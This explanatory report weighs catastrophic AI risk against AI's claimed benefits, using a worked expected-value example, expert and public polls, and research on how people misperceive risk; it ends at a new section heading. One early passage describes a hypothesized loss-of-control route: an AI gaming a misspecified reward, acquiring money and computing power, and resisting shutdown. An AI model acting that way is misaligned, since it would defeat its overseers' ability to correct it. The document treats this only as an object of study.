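# Can catastrophic AI risk be set aside for the sake of AI's benefits?

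## What does it mean to set a catastrophic risk aside?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems, or people using them, will kill or permanently disempower a large part of humanity. The worry predates today's AI systems. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good described a machine that could repeatedly improve its own intelligence until it far surpassed human intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the dangers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, left Google in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists him among the prominent figures who call for strong safeguards against catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) covered the more recent departure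 of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of racing to build systems they cannot fully control.

Many people who have heard such warnings still think the risk should count for little in decisions about AI. Some discount the danger because it lies in the future, seems improbable, or has little evidence behind it. Others accept the danger as described but judge the benefits to be larger. The two groups are easy to confuse because both recommend pressing on with AI.

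### What counts as a catastrophe

Swoboda and colleagues find that people on both sides of the AI debate switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things. The difference affects the arithmetic later in this report. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe it as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and count a permanent dystopia as one. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be catastrophic by any definition, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt.

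*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the death of billions would not be extinction if any humans survived, and that the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily lead to extinction, since people live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Some people who warn about AI do mean literal extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the outcome he fears as "literally everyone on the planet dying".

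Discussions of how AI could do this usually describe one of two routes. The first is misuse or accident. A malicious group might use AI to design a pathogen or a chemical weapon, or a company might accidentally leak a dangerous system. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of researchers who in 2022 altered an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. These were only designs, and someone would still have had to make and spread the substances.

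The second route is loss of control over systems with harmful goals. A "goal" here is a result that a system's behaviour steers towards, whether or not the system is conscious. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review the argument in *Artificial Intelligence*. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding results, and the reward can miss what they wanted. For example, designers who hoped that a system would win a boat-racing video game rewarded it for points, and it went in circles collecting points. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would tend to acquire money and computing power and to resist shutdown. If such systems far outmatched people, or merely outnumbered them, people might lose the ability to correct them. Competing companies and governments might deploy them anyway, particularly if testing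 did not reveal the faults. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the argument as a case that the risk is plausible, well short of proof, and each step has its critics.

### What AI might bring if it goes well

The largest claimed benefit of AI is faster economic growth. Hendrycks and colleagues, who write about AI's risks, note that farming began hundreds of thousands of years after the first *Homo sapiens*, industry thousands of years after farming, and AI only centuries after industry. They think AI could plausibly cause the next acceleration. In medicine, AI already helps researchers design drugs, and enthusiasts expect it to speed the search for cures. Some of the support for this is itself only expectation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports on a poll of 250 people, nearly all of whom expected AI to bring forward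 an important discovery in their field, assuming the discovery would take ten years without it. Better medicine would also lengthen lives. People who are now old or ill might receive treatments that would otherwise come too late, and the boldest hope is that AI would help slow ageing itself.

### A worked example

Comparisons between a risk and a benefit usually start from expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. If the outcomes have values v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

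EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

A bet on a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and costs $40 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $40 = $30, although no single toss pays $30.

Now take a programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. There is a 5% chance that, ten years from now, the programme kills all 8 billion people. (Scripps News gives the present population as 8.3 billion; the round number is easier to work with.) The chance is one-off, so if the moment passes safely the danger is over. In the other 95% of cases the programme goes well and brings large benefits. The expected number of deaths is

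0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000,000.

The 5% is an illustration, not a forecast, but people who work on AI do state the risk as a probability. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The 400 million deaths in this example are an expected number, since either everyone dies or no one does. The number is useful for comparing a small chance of an enormous loss with more ordinary harms. It is twice the 200 million deaths that Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to the Black Death, which is itself a high estimate. The figure includes only people alive at the time. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of everyone who would have been born later is a further loss, and those who think it is would say that 400 million badly understates the stakes.

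### Disregarding and outweighing

Disregarding a risk means giving it little or no weight, whereas concluding that the benefits outweigh it requires giving it full weight.

In the example, disregarding the risk means replacing the 400 million expected deaths with a smaller number, perhaps zero. One person discounts the deaths because they are ten years away. Another thinks a small enough chance can be treated as zero and that 5% is small enough. A third refuses to multiply by a probability that no data support. Once the number is zero, the size of the benefits no longer matters, and even a programme that promised only slightly better spam filters would pass.

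Outweighing leaves the 400 million alone and looks at what stands against it. Let B be the benefits of success, converted into the number of saved lives that would be equally good. The programme is worth launching, on expected value, if

0.95 × B > 400 million,

which means that B has to exceed about 421 million lives. If the benefits were worth 100 million lives, the expected gain would be 95 million and the programme would fail the test badly. If they were worth a billion, the expected gain would be 950 million and it would pass.

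Anyone who disregards a catastrophic risk has to defend a general rule about how to treat risks, and that rule must apply to other cases too. If a delay of ten years is reason enough to ignore 400 million deaths, it is also reason to ignore a dam that engineers expect to burst in ten years. The rule also applies to the benefits of superintelligence, such as cures and growth, which lie in the future too. The evidence for them is not obviously firmer than the evidence for the danger, so anyone who dismisses the catastrophe as speculative while counting the benefits at full value has to explain why.

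The argument that the benefits outweigh the risk needs no special rule of this kind, but it does need an estimate of the benefits and a way to convert income, health and extra years of life into deaths avoided. It also needs a reason to think that a slower or safer programme could not deliver most of the same benefits, since the example compares only launching with doing nothing, and there are usually other choices. Evidence that the benefits are smaller than advertised can refute this argument, but it would not change the conclusion of someone who had already set the risk to zero.

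Disputing the probability of a catastrophe is also different from setting the risk aside. Someone who has good grounds for putting the chance at one in a million, and who multiplies that by 8 billion people to get 8,000 expected deaths, has not disregarded the risk. Whether such grounds exist depends on facts about AI and the world, which no principle for handling risk can settle. A low estimate also doesn't commit anyone to inaction. Bales and colleagues describe theorists who think a catastrophe is unlikely but still want the danger studied and, if possible, reduced.

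Public statements tend to mix these positions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity is "very unlikely and speculative", in a passage that Swoboda and colleagues quote. "Very unlikely" is an estimate of the risk, and if it is right, the expected deaths fall accordingly, but "speculative" describes the evidence, and someone could accept that description and conclude that nobody knows whether the risk is large or small. Mitchell added that the focus on extinction takes attention away from more important present problems. This third point is about what public debate should focus on, and someone could agree with it while putting the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

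### What probabilities experts give

Several groups have asked AI researchers and forecasters for numerical estimates. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish on AI. Its *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results of the fourth round came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

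A second source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's latest figures on catastrophe. The panel answered for both slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The programme in the worked example fits the rapid-progress assumption. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds.

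| Source | When asked | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' fourth survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers who published at six leading AI venues in 2023 | Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power; no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | AI experts on the LEAP panel | Chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end | Median 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 |
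| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | Same | Same | Same | Median 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | 272 international AI experts | Chance of a catastrophic outcome in 2025–2030 from each of 24 AI risks, for example over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, under business as usual | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

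The rows measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. A 5% chance of a catastrophe that only just meets the LEAP threshold comes to 40 million expected deaths, a tenth of the figure in the worked example. A 10% chance of a million deaths comes to 100,000 expected deaths, and a purely financial loss could meet the Delphi threshold with no deaths. Probabilities are higher for still lower thresholds. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

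The AI Impacts question comes closest to asking about existential catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 version, in which respondents estimated how likely AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. By the end of 2024 the median had doubled while the mean had barely moved, which suggests that the change came mostly from people in the middle and lower part of the range.

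The researchers' answers varied widely around the median. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. A quarter of the researchers thought the chance was 1% or less, and another quarter thought it was at least 25%. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, according to Portfolio, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The results also depend heavily on who answers. Before a Harvard event on AI and extinction, the audience's average answer to a very similar question was 50.5%.

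How far to trust such figures is a separate question, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection and framing effects among the known biases of expert surveys. But whether the benefits outweigh the risk depends on which figure is used. Suppose again that success would be worth a billion lives. At a 5% risk, the expected gain is 950 million lives against 400 million expected deaths. At the researchers' median of 10%, it is 900 million against 800 million, and at their mean of 18.3%, it is about 817 million against 1.46 billion. These calculations assume that every bad outcome kills everyone, which the survey question did not. Expected deaths exceed the expected gain once the risk is above one in nine, a threshold well inside the middle half of the researchers' answers.

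## Who thinks that AI's benefits exceed its risks?

Pollsters rarely ask the general public how probable a catastrophe is. Instead, they ask whether AI's risks are high, or whether its benefits outweigh them. Most Americans do not think the risks are small, contrary to a common belief. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,023 American adults to rate AI's benefits and its risks "for society as a whole". Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report that 57% rated the risks high or very high, while 25% rated the benefits that way. Only 6% rated the risks low or very low. Pew asked half of the sample to explain their ratings of the risks, but only 119 people in that half had rated them low, too few for Pew to analyse their reasons.

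### How Americans compare the two

Most Americans who see large benefits from AI also see large risks. In Pew's survey, 15% of adults rated both high, which is about three-fifths of those who rated the benefits high. That share is close to the 57% of all adults who rated the risks high. People with a postgraduate degree were more likely than people with at most a high-school diploma to rate the benefits high (33% against 20%). They were also more likely to rate the risks high (61% against 51%), partly because fewer of them were unsure.

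Separate ratings of AI's benefits and risks don't show which a person thinks is larger. Some polls have asked for the comparison directly, including Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) and YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A third question, in Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), made people choose between two statements. Pew's surveys this year asked broader questions, about AI's future effect on society in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and about people's feelings in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

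| Source | When asked | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 13–18 May 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Agree or disagree: "On balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks" | 35% agree, 37% disagree, 27% neither |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult US citizens | Whether AI's benefits for society outweigh its drawbacks | Benefits 25%, drawbacks 36%, about equal 20%, don't know 19% |
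| Research!America | January 2026 | US adults | Whether AI has "tremendous potential" to improve my life, or poses "significant risks to my quality of life" | Potential 43%, risks 49%, not sure about 9% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | AI's effect on society over the next 20 years | Positive 16%, negative 40%, equally both 31%, not sure 13% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes you more excited or more concerned | Excited 9%, concerned 52%, equally both 37% |

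None of these polls found a majority who think the benefits exceed the risks. Verasight's result is a tie, because its two-point gap is well within the margin of error. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the 35% may be slightly too high. The highest share for the benefits, 43%, comes from a question about the respondent's own life, and people generally expect AI to be better for themselves than for society. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 23% expected AI to benefit them personally, while 16% expected it to benefit society.

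Research!America's respondents once favored AI's benefits. In 2020, about 52% chose the statement about AI's potential and about 33% chose the one about its risks. Pew Research Center (2025) shows when opinion shifted. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. By August 2023 it was 52%, and it has stayed within two points of that since. Research!America attributes the change in its own poll to people learning more about AI. That may be right, but neither series can separate the effect of knowledge from that of other causes, such as a growing fear of losing work. In June 2026, 71% of American adults told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades.

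### Where people are more optimistic

Medicine is the main field in which Americans have expected AI to do more good than harm. In August 2024, 44% expected it to have a positive effect on medical care and 19% a negative one, while fewer than a quarter expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs (Pew Research Center, *What the data says about Americans' views of artificial intelligence*, 2026). But Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that Americans were split on whether AI would improve or worsen patients' outcomes, and that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment.

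People who use AI often are less worried about it than people who rarely do, but even they are more often concerned than excited. Among Americans who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, 42% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned, according to Kennedy and colleagues. Among those who interacted with it less than several times a week, the figures were 62% and 4%. It is unclear whether using AI makes people like it or people who like it use it more. Young adults are an exception to the pattern. They use chatbots more than older adults do, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Younger adults were themselves divided. Research!America found that 57% of people aged 25 to 34 chose the statement about AI's potential, while 60% of those aged 18 to 24 chose the one about its risks.

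Worry is also lower in many other countries. Pew asked its question about excitement and concern in 25 countries, and Mynavi News' *AIが広がるほど“不安も増加” 米国人の約半数が警戒* (2026), a Japanese press account, reports medians of 34% more concerned than excited, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited. In Japan, 28% were more concerned and 55% felt both equally. People in the typical country were more likely than Americans to have mixed feelings but only slightly more likely to be enthusiastic, though enthusiasm may be common in some individual countries.

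The gap between specialists and the public is larger. In April 2025, Pew Research Center reported that AI experts were far more positive than American adults about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. More than half of the experts viewed AI's future favourably, according to Mynavi News. But both groups wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives and worried that government oversight would be too lax.

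Experts know more about AI than the public does, but they have also chosen to work on it, and it is hard to say how much each of these explains the gap in optimism. Experts can expect AI to do a great deal of good without thinking that a catastrophe is very unlikely. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which drew on a different sample of specialists, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power at 5%, and the median was higher in the next round.

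### Investors and officials who put the benefits first

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is one of the most influential AI optimists. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is code that people build and control, with no motives of its own. He also complained that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that it is a form of murder when people die because the AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing.

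The June essay disputes the probability of a catastrophe and the evidence for it. The manifesto counts lives that AI could save, but Andreessen never puts a number on the risk or compares it with the benefits. In the worked example, the benefits of success have to exceed about 421 million lives, so it is not enough to show that delay would lead to some deaths. If the June essay is right that the risk is practically zero, no such comparison is necessary, so the manifesto depends on the essay. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and gains when they grow, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but does not refute them.

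The US administration took a similar position in 2025. Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that this did not mean dropping all safety concerns, but that focus mattered. His remarks were about what deserves attention and leave open how large he thought the danger was. The administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, focused mostly on removing obstacles to building AI, but it also called for the government to test advanced systems for national-security dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and to fund research on controlling AI. The administration therefore gave some weight to catastrophic risk while presenting speed as the priority.

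Gottfried and colleagues found that in February 2026, 2% of US adults thought AI was developing too slowly, while 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. About six in ten lacked confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

### Which risks people have in mind

People can want AI to slow down without fearing that it will kill everyone. Research!America's statement about risks mentions "job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data", so the 49% who chose it were not expressing a view on catastrophe. Most of the other questions don't define "risk", so respondents decide for themselves what it means.

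In a 2025 survey, Pew asked 1,515 people who had rated AI's risks high to give their main reason in their own words. Pew then sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several.

| Main reason for rating AI's risks high | Share of the 1,515 |
|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| It makes information less accurate or harder to trust | 18% |
| Concerns over human control of AI | 17% |
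| Criminals and other ill-intentioned people will misuse it | 11% |
| It will put people out of work | 9% |

The answers about control come closest to the loss-of-control route to catastrophe. Among the 57% of adults who rated the risks high, Pew Research Center counts 9% under "AI taking over" and 8% under "No control over AI". The 9% is about 5% of all adults, and even that group probably includes people who meant something milder than permanent human disempowerment. The category "No control over AI" is vaguer still. Under concerns about control, Kennedy and colleagues quote a man who worried that society would be too slow to regulate AI and who mentioned neither extinction nor an AI with goals of its own. Pew's list has no separate category for extinction or engineered pathogens, and its examples of misuse are ordinary crimes.

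The other respondents may still think a catastrophe is possible. Pew asked for the main reason, and a teacher who watches pupils stop thinking for themselves may name that first while also believing that AI could one day kill a great many people. People answer an open question with what comes to mind, which is often something from their daily life.

YouGov asked respondents which causes they thought most likely to bring about human extinction, and let them pick up to three. Sixteen percent picked "robots / artificial intelligence", which put AI fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid or meteor (22%). The margin of error was 3.8 points, so AI was statistically level with volcanoes and tsunamis (15%). Among adults under 30, 21% picked AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over.

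The YouGov poll is better evidence than the general polls that most Americans did not see AI as a leading threat to human survival in August 2025. But YouGov asked people to rank causes, not to say how likely each one was. A person who put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, and the chances from nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic at 6% each, would leave AI out. Someone who thought extinction by any cause almost inconceivable might still tick AI as the least implausible cause. The share of Americans who take the danger seriously could therefore be higher or lower than 16%.

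Even surveys that ask about global risks can define them too broadly to single out catastrophes. A 2018 survey of Americans, whose questionnaire is in GovAI's *Appendix B*, defined a global risk as an event that could cause "a significant negative impact" for at least 10% of the world's population. A worldwide recession would fit that definition even if nobody died.

A poll that asks people to weigh benefits against risks also doesn't show which risks they considered or how much they value the benefits. Two people who agree on the 5% risk in the worked example can give opposite answers to Verasight's question if only one of them thinks success is worth that risk. Someone who likes using chatbots for work and has never thought about extinction may also agree that the benefits outweigh the risks. Verasight's 35% could include many such people or very few.

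## How do people come to feel that the risk is small?

Most people who tell a pollster whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks are reporting an impression rather than a calculation of expected deaths. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people form impressions of risk, mostly using older hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and cars. Several of the mechanisms they found could make the risk of an AI catastrophe feel smaller than the evidence warrants, and others could make it feel larger.

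### Liking a technology

Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found, in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, that people who judge a technology high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. One might expect the opposite, because societies tend to ban whatever is both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous activities that remain should be more useful than average. People's ratings followed their overall opinion of the technology, and those who liked it saw large benefits and little danger.

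In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed that people's liking for a technology comes before their judgments of its risks and benefits. On their account, listing and weighing the dangers of nuclear power is hard work, so people rely on their general feeling about it, and they use the same feeling to judge its benefits. This mental shortcut is called the "affect heuristic" because psychologists call feeling "affect". But the 1994 finding could also be explained if people had worked out the difference between risks and benefits and reported that net figure whichever one they were asked about.

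To separate the two explanations, Finucane's team gave some people less time to think. Fifty-four psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 activities and technologies, once for risk and once for benefit. Twenty-eight of them had 5.2 seconds per item, and the other 26 had no time limit. If the inverse link came from calculation, time pressure should have weakened it, but the link was stronger in the hurried group. Within each student's ratings, the correlation between risk and benefit averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. (At −1, one rating always falls as the other rises, and at 0 they are unrelated.) With so few students, this difference just missed statistical significance, even on a lenient test. The gap was wider for correlations calculated across students for each item, which averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it.

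The second experiment is closer to how most people encounter AI, through claims about what it can do for them. Students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. The text praising nuclear power mentioned plentiful energy and freedom from oil imports. It did not mention accidents or waste, but students still rated the risk lower after reading it. However, when a text succeeded in changing the rating it was about, the other rating moved in the predicted direction only 45% of the time, and in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

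Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives the average change, on a ten-point scale, in the rating that the text did not discuss.

| What the text said | Rating it did not discuss | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
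| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Praising the benefits lowered perceived risk, as in the original experiment, but criticizing them did not raise it, contrary to the theory. The largest effect was that warnings about risk lowered people's opinion of the benefits, so someone who hears mostly about AI's dangers may come to underrate its usefulness. Efendic and colleagues also caution that neither version of the experiment proves that feeling is the cause. People may simply read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

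Some evidence suggests the same pattern holds for AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans to each rate 15 of 71 statements about AI in the next decade, such as "improves our health" and "is misused by criminals". Statements rated as riskier were also rated as less useful (a correlation of −0.52). This is weak evidence of bias, because some of the statements describe outcomes, such as misuse by criminals, that really are both harmful and useless. People who saw more risk across their 15 statements also saw less benefit (−0.64), which fits the affect heuristic better. But someone with good reasons to think AI is both dangerous and overrated would give the same ratings.

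Americans' answers to a Pew survey do not fit the pattern, since those who rated AI's benefits high were no less likely than adults in general to rate its risks high. Perhaps people who are asked about AI as a whole can think of both a good use and a bad one.

Where the affect heuristic does operate, it is especially misleading about catastrophic risk from AI, because the same abilities produce the benefits and the dangers. The drug-design system that generated designs for chemical weapons is an example. News that AI has designed a remarkable medicine is therefore a reason to raise one's estimates of both the good and the harm AI could do. Someone who relies on a general good feeling would instead raise their estimate of the benefits and lower their estimate of the risk.

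### Events that come easily to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described another short cut, availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They asked whether K is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Most people chose the first, because words are easier to recall by their first letter, but K is more often third. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found a similar error about causes of death. Fatal accidents make the news more often than deaths from disease, and people thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did. Disease actually killed more than ten times as many.

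Availability and affect also work together. In an experiment summarised by Newswise, Emir Efendić varied how 143 people recalled examples and how they felt, then had them judge risks. Recall was more strongly connected with their judgments than feelings were, but it also changed their feelings.

No AI system has killed a large part of humanity, so nobody can recall an example. People remember Hiroshima and Covid-19, and in a YouGov poll, more respondents picked nuclear war and pandemics than AI as likely causes of human extinction. This fits the availability heuristic, but the poll can't establish that availability is the reason. An asteroid also ranked above AI, even though nobody has lived through a large impact. However, films and dinosaurs supply plenty of images of one.

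Memory is often a sensible guide to risk. If kettles regularly exploded, most people would have heard of a case. But memory is a poor guide to a danger with a new cause. In July 1945, no one could remember a single bomb destroying a city, but one destroyed Hiroshima the next month.

### Good experiences with everyday products

Pew's surveys found that frequent users of AI tend to worry less about it. A 2004 experiment by Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev on how people learn about rare events suggests one possible reason. Participants chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss. Others had to learn the odds by sampling each option as often as they liked, and only 28% of them took it. They typically drew about 15 times across both options, so many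 of them saw the large loss rarely or never. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of loss has a 48% chance of seeing no loss at all (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

A person who has asked a chatbot thousands of questions has a far larger sample, but it doesn't show whether a catastrophe will come later. In the worked example, the catastrophe can happen only once, ten years from now, and any number of harmless conversations could come before it. Everyday use also reveals some kinds of fault better than others. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States realistic stories about a fictional chatbot. Participants widely recognised failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, for example in how developers collect and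 use data. The loss-of-control argument is about faults that arise in training, which users cannot inspect.

The effect of knowing more about AI is less clear. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which more knowledgeable people tended to underestimate AI's risks. But Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. Using AI and understanding it may have opposite effects on how risky it seems.

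*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 139 students, mostly in computer science and data science. When the survey named a risk outright, students in AI-related fields expressed more concern than others. When it described a product, such as a system for ranking job applicants, and left them to notice the risk, the same students saw less risk than others did, and they were more willing to adopt AI. Only 23 of the students came from other fields, so the comparison is shaky. If it holds up, an AI specialist could sincerely agree that AI is dangerous and still overlook the danger in the system in front of them.

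### Very large numbers of deaths

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues carried out the best-known study of how people respond to scale. They asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. The offers hardly changed even though the number of birds rose a hundredfold, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. A common explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and pay according to how that makes them feel.

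The economist Michael Hanemann objected that the questionnaire had also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the whole population. Someone who paid attention to those phrases would have seen three small losses. Later surveys have often found that people do offer more money to save more, though rarely in proportion.

Even a weak form of scope insensitivity matters for catastrophic risk. If someone feels that the death of 8 billion people is twice as bad as the death of 8 million, they give each death in the larger disaster one five-hundredth of the weight, because there are a thousand times as many deaths. People misjudge benefits in the same way. The programme in the worked example breaks even at about 421 million lives, but hardly anyone can feel whether promised cures are worth 40 million lives or 4 billion, so feelings are a poor guide to this comparison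 whichever side they favour.

Human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published an experiment on how people think about this. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who cares chiefly about humanity's long future should pick the second, since people could recover from the loss of 80%. In a British sample, only 23% did.

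The answers varied widely with the wording. When the question was about zebras, 44% thought the step to extinction was the greater one. The share was 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, and 50% when participants were reminded of the long-term consequences. It rose to 77% when participants were told that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that most people focus on the immediate deaths and do not think about what would follow unless prompted.

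Their experiment suggests that many people have no settled opinion on the matter, since one sentence about the future changed the answer of a quarter of them. Someone who feels that extinction by AI would be roughly as bad as a terrible war may have reached that view by reflection, or may never have thought about later generations. The experiment doesn't show that the 23% were right, because the majority answered correctly if people who never exist lose nothing.

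### Money, careers and expertise

People who profit from AI have a motive to believe it is safe. A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested how this kind of motive affects judgment. Pairs of participants read the same evidence from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the injured man claimed $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. When participants knew their role before they read the evidence, plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than defendants'. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $7,000. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen during the reading, as people noticed and remembered whatever helped their side. The bonus gave them a reason to be accurate, and they presumably believed they were.

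Investors and employees of AI companies have much more at stake than those participants had, and they choose what to read. But no one assigns people at random to jobs in AI, so it is hard to say how much their interests shape their beliefs. People who fear the technology may avoid the industry or leave it, which would make those who remain look complacent even if no one's opinion had changed. Some insiders, such as Hubinger at Anthropic, are very worried.

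Some experts may also feel that the risk is small because they haven't looked closely at the case for worry. In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts' views on AI safety and their familiarity with its main ideas. The answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the loss-of-control argument's claim that the same resources help with almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

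Field's result could mean that experts would worry more if they knew the arguments. It could equally mean that people who find the subject unconvincing stop reading about it, or that people who already worry are more likely to learn its vocabulary. An expert might also know the idea without knowing its name. The survey does show that much expert unconcern does not come from considering the arguments and rejecting them. An AI researcher's low estimate of the risk deserves more weight if the researcher can say which step of the argument fails.

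### Why the risk can also feel too large

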